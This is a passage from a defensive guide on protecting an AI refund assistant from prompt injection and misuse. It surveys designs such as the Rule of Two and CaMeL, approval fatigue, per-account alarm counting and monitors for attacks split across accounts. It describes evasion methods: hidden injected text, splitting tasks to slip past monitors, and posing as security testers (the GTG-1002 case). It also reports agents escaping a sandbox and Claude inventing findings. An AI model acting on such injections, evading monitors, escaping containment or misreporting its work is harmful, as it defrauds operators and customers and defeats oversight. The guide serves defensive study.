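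A permitted tool can also do more than the operator intended. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Their test environment had no direct internet access, but they could use a mirror, a local store of software packages. They exchanged messages through it, then got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it and in another company's systems. The retailer should therefore examine everything each tool makes possible, including uses unrelated to its purpose.

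### Three conditions that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. EchoLeak, in which a stranger's email made Copilot send out confidential data, met all three. Removing any one of them would have prevented the theft.

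Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. His objection is strongest when all three conditions hold and only the screen prevents data theft. If the agent can't send anything out, attacks that the screen misses can't steal data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based on three properties: an agent can process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

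Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

Meta's version suits the retailer better because its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. An improper refund costs the retailer money even if no data leaks. The retailer's assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' files, sees customers' orders and pays refunds.

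The retailer could let the assistant pay refunds until it opens an outside file, then withdraw the refund tool for the rest of the session. David C recommends a similar rule, which comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant that has read the warranty could then do only what the kettle's seller is allowed to do, which doesn't include refunding the retailer's money.

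The Rule of Two would not stop the seller's original trick of having the assistant describe cracks as normal wear. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious results, such as misinformation in a reply, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### Approval by a person

People who are asked to approve each risky action start approving by habit, so their approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If 99 of every 100 requests are legitimate, careful reading seldom turns anything up. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) worries that people who face constant requests will end up agreeing to everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

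Some attacks are also hard for an alert person to see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Reviewing a draft through a voice interface is even harder.

An attacker who controls the assistant can make it ask for approval repeatedly. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests will probably miss at least one of twenty, as would a detector with the same catch rate if the attacker kept rewording a message. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a reviewer whose catch rate starts at 90% and falls as requests increase. When this reviewer was the only safeguard, an attacker in full control of the model got a severe action approved in every episode. When the reviewer did not tire, the attacker still succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. Having software refuse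 every request after the first in an episode reduced the attacker's success rate to 17.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

These figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer, and the researchers didn't test real reviewers. But a limit on requests takes little effort to set up, and software can enforce it.

In the simulation, sending the most severe actions to the reviewer added nothing when strict software checks had already blocked the bad ones. Asking the reviewer about milder, permitted actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text helped more. It reduced the average harm from a model fully controlled by the attacker from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 10.

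The approval request should come from the retailer's software, because a hijacked assistant may write a misleading summary. The request can show the reviewer the amount, the order's history, the card that will receive the money and any outside file that the assistant has read.

### Checking actions and replies in ordinary code

When the assistant requests a refund, ordinary code can check the order number, amount and destination against the retailer's records, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the conversation was.

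Aljumaily and colleagues tested four levels of such checks on agents running on two small open models. The agents had 13 tasks, with 156 attack episodes for each model and type of check. The middle columns of the table give the share of episodes in which the attacker's goal was carried out. The last column comes from a separate test of 33 working attacks, many of which disguised the details of a tool request:

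| Check | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Let through, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | – |
| Permitted tools only | 42% | 67% | 27 |
| Simple checks on details | 10% | 21% | 18 |
| Stricter checks on details | 9% | 22% | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% | 1 |

With the strictest checks in place, the larger model still tried to carry out the attacker's action in 84% of episodes, but only 8% of the attacks succeeded. The successful attacks were all on one task, in which the agent wrote a false status report. The agent had permission to write the report, and code that checks permissions can't verify that the contents are true. The larger model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without these checks.

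Simple and strict checks did equally well with the real models because the attacks on them didn't disguise their details. In the separate test, some attacks used tricks such as putting a list of recipients in a field meant for one, and the simple checks let through three times as many attacks as the strict ones. Both real models are small, and the attacks on them came from a fixed set.

Code can also check the model's replies. Deep and colleagues ran a long campaign of attacks to extract secrets from a system prompt. The output filters that held throughout leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks by the paper's count, though it also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

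The filter had an easy task here, because it only had to find a few known secrets that an ordinary reply had no reason to contain. The measurement also favoured the filter, because the scoring program searched for exact text, just as the filter did. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses such replies, and advise operators to keep secrets out of prompts altogether.

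The retailer can use an output filter to block card numbers or its own access tokens, but it can't list every misleading sentence about cracked kettles for the filter to block.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these measures. Suppose a customer writes, "Send my replacement kettle to the office address in the attached letter."

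First, a model that can plan actions reads her request but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, along these lines:

```
order = find_order("kettle")
address = ask_reader("Find the office address", letter)
send_replacement(order, address)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. At the second line it calls another model, which extracts an address from the letter. This model has no tools, and the planning model never receives the letter or the address.

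As the program runs, the software labels each value with its source and who may read it. The address comes from an outside file, so the software labels it, and anything derived from it, as untrusted.

Before each action, the software checks the labels against the retailer's rules. One rule might allow replacements to go only to an address the customer has saved or confirmed. The software would therefore stop at the third line and ask her to confirm the address.

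A hidden instruction in the letter to refund another order has no effect, because the program has no refund step. A hidden instruction to return a false address is more dangerous, since the reading model may follow it. Willison explains that his earlier design, which had two models but no labels, was vulnerable to this attack. CaMeL's labels let the software catch the address before the kettle is sent, but the customer still has to read the address before she confirms.

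CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop. The man with the coat would be the user, so the model would make its plan from his request. The retailer can still stop him with a rule against refunds after the return period, but that rule would work just as well without the rest of CaMeL.

### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. None of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

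Some operators would lose more than the seven-point difference suggests. CaMeL has trouble when the agent must read outside text to find out what to do. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. At the retailer, a customer might ask the assistant to follow the return steps in a seller's letter. The planning model can't write those steps into its program because it hasn't seen the letter. The software could ask the customer to approve each new step, but she may then start approving them out of habit.

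Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions in the outside content, such as a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. Agents using CaMeL or either of two other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

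Those tasks are also risky without a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the assistant had to work out what to do from the content. An operator who wants an assistant to handle such requests has to accept some of that risk or involve a person.

CaMeL doesn't try to prevent false statements in a reply. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak. In one, the attacker causes an error, and the error itself reveals something about the private data. Operators have to write and maintain the rules, which Willison expects to be difficult even for people with security experience.

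### Testing these defences against adaptive attackers

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for defences outside the model came mostly from fixed lists of attacks, the same kind of test that had made detectors look strong. In June 2026 they published an adaptive test of Progent, which checks every tool request against rules about permitted tools and details. Code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and updates them during the task. Their attack targeted this model by describing the malicious action as harmless, necessary and already authorised.

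The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and did tasks from three areas of AgentDojo. The figures are averages over three runs:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
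| User's task completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up, but the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues caution that they tested only one weak agent, one hand-written attack and eight user tasks per area, and that the office tasks couldn't show any benefit because no attack succeeded there to begin with. The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They conclude that the result is consistent with code being harder to attack than a detector, but doesn't establish it. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach, and the study was not peer-reviewed.

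Ma and colleagues found some support for this using a stronger attacker, a language model that kept revising its injections after learning only whether each had succeeded. They tested five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The revised attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. The success rate against the detector PIGuard, for instance, rose from zero to 28%.

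Neither result shows whether an attacker could succeed using only permitted actions, which Narisetty and colleagues say should be tested next. Progent may also be hard to use in a larger system. Li and colleagues found that it became much less useful when agents had more tools, because accurate permissions were difficult to assign.

### Which refunds need a screen and which need a person

The retailer can now sort its refunds by what the decision depends on. The limits here are invented:

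| Refund | Who or what decides | Role of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Returned on time, item scanned at the warehouse, money to the original card | Code, using the retailer's records | None |
| Lost or damaged item worth up to $20, first claim on the account this year | Code, up to a daily total | Reduces a loss that is already limited |
| Larger claim that depends on a photograph or file | A person | Warns the reviewer about suspicious text |
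| Late return, different card or any other exception | A person; the assistant has no tool for it | None |

The first kind needs no screen because nothing in the conversation affects the decision. The customer's message starts the process, and code then checks the delivery date, the warehouse scan and the amount paid. An injection could at most start a refund that the customer was already due. But the records must be reliable. A dishonest warehouse worker could still scan a friend's undamaged coat as faulty, so the retailer needs its usual controls on staff.

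For small claims, the retailer accepts some losses in exchange for speed. Suppose its software pays at most $5,000 a day without review and sends further claims to staff. An attack that works every time then costs the retailer no more than $5,000 a day, even if the attacker has thousands of accounts. The attacker could still use up the allowance and make honest customers wait. The same limit caps losses to customers who lie about missing parcels.

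Staff review the requests that code doesn't settle. The retailer gets 20,000 refund requests a day, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 83 people working eight-hour shifts. If code settles 19,000 of them, the remaining 1,000 take about 33 hours, or a little over four shifts. Reviewers may also be less likely to approve by habit when the queue is shorter and the requests in it require real decisions.

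Warranty claims still depend partly on the screen. The retailer can have a model without tools read the warranty and allow it to answer only "covered", "not covered" or "unclear", a restriction that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for models that read untrusted files. The seller's hidden text then can't trigger a refund, but it can still change the answer to "not covered" and make the customer lose her claim. A cap on refunds doesn't help her, but a detector that finds the hidden text does if the retailer has a person read the warranty before turning her down.

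## Following users over time and responding to alarms

Limits on refunds reduce what an attacker gains from each success, but they don't stop him from trying again. A detector that checks one message at a time will miss that the man with the coat has already sent his request in 19 other wordings, that five new accounts have attached the same doctored warranty, or that six claims are for the same broken cup. To find these patterns, the retailer has to compare messages, conversations and accounts.

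### Counting alarms

Suppose a detector flags 70% of attacks and the man makes 20 attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one gets past the screen is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. But he will also set off about 14 alarms, and the retailer can count them. If each of n messages raises an alarm with probability q, the chance of at least m alarms is

1 − Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

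where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i messages out of n. The man has only about one chance in 26 million of raising fewer than three alarms.

An ordinary user of a chat service might send 200 messages a month to a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

| Alarms in the month | Ordinary user, 200 messages | Attacker, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | over 99.99% |
| At least two | 1.7% | over 99.99% |
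| At least three | 0.11% | over 99.99% |

Suppose the service has 100,000 such users and 50 such attackers. If staff investigate every account with an alarm, they open about 18,200 cases a month, and 0.3% of them concern attackers. If they use the same detector but wait for an account's third alarm, they open about 160 cases, and 31% concern attackers.

However, the third alarm often comes too late to prevent harm. The man has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one attempt past the screen before the third alarm. The retailer can therefore respond to the first alarm, for example by holding refunds on the account for a day, and bring in a member of staff at the third. The first response has to be mild because almost one in five ordinary users will experience it every month.

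### Why real alarms are not independent

Suppose a teacher preparing a computer security course sends 200 messages a month, full of examples that look like attacks, and the detector flags 10% of the messages. She will trigger about 20 false alarms a month, so a three-alarm rule will flag her every month.

If one user in a hundred is like her and the rest never raise an alarm, the average false alarm rate is still 0.1%. But 1% of ordinary users reach three alarms, almost nine times as many as the formula predicts. In the service with 100,000 users, that is 1,000 ordinary users a month, mostly the same people each time. Attackers make up only 5% of the cases.

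Attacks aren't independent of one another, so a detector that misses one wording may also miss every near-copy of it. Conversely, a faulty app that sends one flagged message three times turns a single event into three alarms.

The retailer should therefore count repeats of the same text once, and give more weight to alarms with different causes. It should also check its own records to see how many accounts confirmed as honest by staff would have reached three alarms, and set the rule accordingly.

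### Scores and summaries for each account

An account score adds up evidence and lets old evidence fade. With a half-life of 30 days, software can update it like this:

new score = old score × 0.5^(days since last update / 30) + points for the latest alarm

An alarm worth 40 points counts for 20 after a month and 10 after two. A customer who sends one odd message a year never builds up a high score, but a patient attacker can also wait for their score to fall.

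Anthropic rates accounts that misuse its models for cyber attacks from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: the threat posed by the person or group, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) add the parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, for example when someone has built working malware but has no known victim. The score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

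An operator also has to decide which messages to keep track of. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied this for harmful tasks that a user has split into harmless-looking questions. They took questions about biology and cyber security that safety-trained models refuse and had a language model break them into parts. For comparison, they did the same with questions that the models answer. Llama Guard 3, the screen for harmful content, barely distinguished the two sets of parts, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the AUROC to 0.76.

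Brown and colleagues then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful prompts. If a classifier reads only a user's latest messages, an attacker can push the revealing ones out of view by asking many ordinary questions. The researchers therefore kept up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from each user's history of up to 400, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history is of limited use to a model that can't work out how the messages relate to each other. Attackers who mixed in enough ordinary questions could still increase the false alarms of every classifier tested.

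In the tea set example, this method would retain the six claims even if the customer asked a hundred questions about opening hours in between, provided each claim looked slightly suspicious. If the claims looked entirely normal, other messages might displace them. A simple database query that counts damage claims per order would work better here than any model.

When a user's history is too long to read in full, one model can summarise each session and another can read a year of summaries together. Guru and colleagues similarly summarised each account's activity and then extracted the attack techniques from the summary. The retailer's software should copy refund amounts and tool requests into each summary directly from the log, because an attacker's text may mislead the model writing the summary.

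### Reading a conversation in order

A monitor can also follow a conversation as it develops. Timing the alarm is hard because it has to come before money is lost, but raising it too early interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial conversations between users and agents. Some contained split tasks and others contained injections. In each harmful conversation, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to a harmful step to when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor got credit for timing only if its first alarm fell inside this window.

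These are the results with the model Gemma 4 as the monitor, at cut-offs that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks, first alarm in window | Injections caught | Injections, first alarm in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation so far, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | no usable cut-off | – |
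| Whole conversation so far, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | almost 100% | 95% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation by a separate query | 93% | 50% | almost 100% | 90% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps against split tasks. But the monitor that judged what the tasks add up to was useless against injections, because it flagged at least 63% of harmless conversations at every cut-off. Judging the agent's actions worked against both split tasks and injections. That approach suits the retailer, whose assistant does harm mainly when it acts.

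Almost all the badly timed alarms on split tasks were too early. This is partly because of how "well-timed" was defined, since the second monitor in the table often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent's first harmful step. If those alarms counted as well-timed, the second monitor would do about as well as the third. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same data they used for scoring. When they fixed the cut-offs in advance, the share of well-timed alarms on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so the results may not hold for real traffic.

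In some conversations, the agent refused to take what would have been its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because nothing harmful happened, but an operator watching an account over time might disagree. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get around refusals among the signs of misuse. Both views are reasonable, since one refused request is weak evidence about a person and ten versions of it are much stronger evidence. The retailer can therefore log the first refusal without interrupting anyone.

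### Connecting accounts

A user can easily escape an account score by opening another account. To find one operation behind several accounts, the operator has to compare what users send across accounts.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a stateful monitor and tested it on cyber security tasks that an attacker had divided among separate accounts. An ordinary monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

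Their monitor starts by giving each request an ordinary suspicion score. It then converts the request into a list of numbers, e, that reflects its meaning, and compares this with the centres c₁, c₂, …, c_M of existing groups of similar requests. The request joins the group with the largest product

e · c_j

or starts a new group if even the largest product is too small. When a group has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Comparing a request with a few group centres is much cheaper than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

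The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%. Both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

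The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and the retailer has thousands of ordinary messages for each attack. A false alarm rate of 1.5% would also be far too high for automatic refusals. With a much stricter cut-off, the retailer could use a monitor like this to choose cases for staff to investigate.

Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found that superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack over several groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to deal with both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of it across accounts. The researchers conclude that the monitor helps against distributed misuse but doesn't solve it, since someone who disguises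 each piece carefully enough can still hide the connection between the pieces.

Grouping can also protect privacy. A model first summarises each conversation without names or order numbers, and software groups the summaries. Staff see only descriptions of the groups, and only for groups that include enough accounts. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, works this way. Brown and colleagues consider periodic regrouping of all past conversations too slow for stopping attacks in progress, but it can show an operator what kinds of misuse exist. Hiding small groups protects individuals, but it also hides an attacker who has only three accounts. The retailer therefore needs a rule for when staff may open the conversations behind a group, for example after an alarm from another source.

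### Misuse found in the laboratories' records

AI developers have published cases that depended on this kind of comparison. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 report about people who used language models at each step of applying for jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter or help with an interview question is harmless on its own, and the fraud becomes clear only when someone looks at the requests together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) also covers an employment fraud run from North Korea, as well as a large extortion operation and the sale of ransomware by a criminal with only basic coding skills.

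The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, several groups of accounts appeared unrelated and used their own tools. Investigators compared the groups' methods and aims and concluded that they were part of one operation linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it.

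The same case shows the limits of keeping records by account. The criminals stole an API key, a code that identifies a customer's software to an AI provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records listed this activity under the company whose key was stolen. A sudden change in an account's activity may therefore mean that someone else is using it.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also found that the number of attack techniques an account used was a poor way to identify the most dangerous users. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. An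 espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used 30 and got the maximum risk score of 100, because it had built software that made the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

### The GTG-1002 espionage case

Anthropic noticed the group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

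The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The software kept track of the overall attack, so no copy needed information about it. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in, and deciding which data to take.

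The role-play worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which no human typist could manage. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

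Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and calls the case the first documented large-scale cyber attack carried out mostly without human intervention. Outside security researchers were sceptical. They couldn't check Anthropic's account because it had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other companies could look for in their own logs. Some also doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed.

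The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic derived it from the volume and timing of requests and can observe only the use of Claude, so it may have missed work that the operators did elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results. Anthropic's 2026 report is easier to check, since it names malware and some internet domains that attackers used.

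These doubts are mostly about how independently the AI worked. For an operator, it matters more that monitoring over time found an operation whose individual requests looked acceptable, although it did so only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

### Triage and containment

Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should treat attacks as a normal part of running such systems. This means deciding how to respond to alarms before the first one arrives.

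Triage means sorting alarms by how quickly they need a response. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its AI security guide, recommends considering how much damage is possible, how many sessions or systems are affected, and whether the harm is still going on. If an account with three alarms has a refund pending, software should hold the refund immediately. If five accounts attach the same suspicious warranty, a staff member should look at them that day. An odd question about opening hours can wait in a queue or stay in the log unread.

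Containment stops the harm from spreading. The retailer can end the session, withdraw the refund tool or cancel a stolen access key. OWASP advises doing this in the surrounding infrastructure, because a hijacked agent may not respond to instructions and can keep acting while people investigate. The retailer should also quarantine anything the assistant saved to memory during the attack, and copy the evidence before cleaning up.

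Limits on how often people can use the system give staff time to respond. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes about seven days at one attempt a minute. But an attacker with 100 accounts can finish in 100 minutes. The retailer therefore needs a limit for each account and another across all accounts, for instance on the total number of requests for late returns in an hour. An attacker who reaches the total limit can hold up honest customers, as with the daily cap on refunds.

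### Suspension and appeal

Suspension should come after milder measures have failed, unless the danger is immediate. The retailer can first send a warning, then require a person to approve the account's refunds, and then switch off the assistant for that customer while leaving the telephone line open so they can still return a broken kettle.

China's national standard for generative AI services provides for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited inputs. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), appeared in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its English translation (*Cybersecurity Technology*) that it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given China's fierce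 competition and rapid release of new models.

Suspending users for repeated violations has the same problem as counting alarms. If a detector decides which inputs are prohibited, the security teacher will reach the limit sooner than most attackers. People who write about abuse, translate extremist material or moderate a forum may also reach it quickly. A suspension can mean losing their work, their saved conversations or a refund they are owed, and they may not know why it happened. Some will avoid whole subjects for fear of being suspended. Innocent users can also lose an account because someone stole its key, or because they pasted in text from a website without noticing that it contained an injection.

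An employee should therefore read the messages before a long suspension and consider other explanations for them. The notice should tell the customer what kind of activity caused the suspension, how long it lasts and how to appeal, without revealing the detector's rules. A different employee should decide the appeal within days. If the customer wins, the retailer should restore the account, remove the points from its score and record why the alarms were wrong, so that the same detector doesn't suspend her again.

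Some users can show in advance that they have a good reason for unusual requests. Guru and colleagues mention Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend computer systems continue with work that might otherwise be blocked. Such a scheme would help the teacher. But attackers have a reason to apply too, and GTG-1002's operators had already posed as security professionals.

### Notification

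The people harmed by an attack often don't know about it. If the seller's hidden text made the assistant reject warranty claims, the retailer should find every affected customer and reopen their claims. It should also contact the seller, who may have copied the warranty from elsewhere without knowing about the hidden text. If the attacker used a stolen key, its owner needs to know quickly so that she can cancel it and look for other damage.

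The retailer should also tell the model's developer, which may be able to find the same attack at other companies. If personal data has leaked, EU law generally gives the retailer 72 hours to inform the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A useful notice separates what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, and includes details that others can search for.

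### Repairing the detector

After an incident, the retailer can add the attack to the detector's training data. If it trains only on attacks that it caught, the detector will get better at detecting the kinds of attack it could already detect.

Suppose the retailer gets 50 crude attacks and 50 subtle ones a day, and its detector catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The stored examples will be 45 crude attacks and 5 subtle ones. A detector retrained on them will treat subtle attacks as rare, although they make up half the total. Testing on the stored examples is even more misleading, because the old detector caught all of them and would score 100%, when it actually catches 50% of attacks.

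The 832 banned accounts have the same problem on a larger scale, because Guru and colleagues could study only people whom Anthropic had caught, and they chose accounts with enough detail to classify. They then used the findings to expand Anthropic's classifiers and probes. Those changes should help against similar users but can't reveal much about those who never raised suspicion.

The retailer needs examples that reach it in some other way. Customers' complaints, disputed payments and reports from other companies can all reveal attacks that the screen missed, and testers can write new ones. Staff can also read a random sample of messages that raised no alarm. This is slow for the traffic as a whole, but the retailer can concentrate on refund requests. If it samples a share s of them, each attack found there stands for

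1 / s

missed attacks. Suppose 20 attacks a day get past the screen among 20,000 refund requests. Staff who read 1% of the unflagged requests will check about 200 a day, which takes one person most of a shift at two minutes each. They will find about six missed attacks a month, which stand for 600. The estimate is rough, but the six examples are ones that the detector couldn't have supplied.

After the teacher's appeal succeeds, her messages should also go into the training data as harmless examples. Staff should check these labels carefully, because an attacker who wins an appeal with a convincing story could train the detector to let his attack through.

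### Testing again

The retailer should first rerun the recorded attack several times against the repaired system, because the output varies. Testers should then try to get around the repair, with the same knowledge and number of attempts as in earlier tests. The test examples must stay out of the training data, or the detector may pass only because it was trained on them.

A repaired detector can also make the account rules much stricter by accident. Suppose retraining helps it catch more attacks but raises its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Under the independence assumption, the share of ordinary users with three or more alarms in 200 messages rises about sevenfold, from 0.11% to 0.78%. The retailer should recalculate these figures before the new detector goes live, and run it alongside the old one for a few weeks without letting it suspend anyone.
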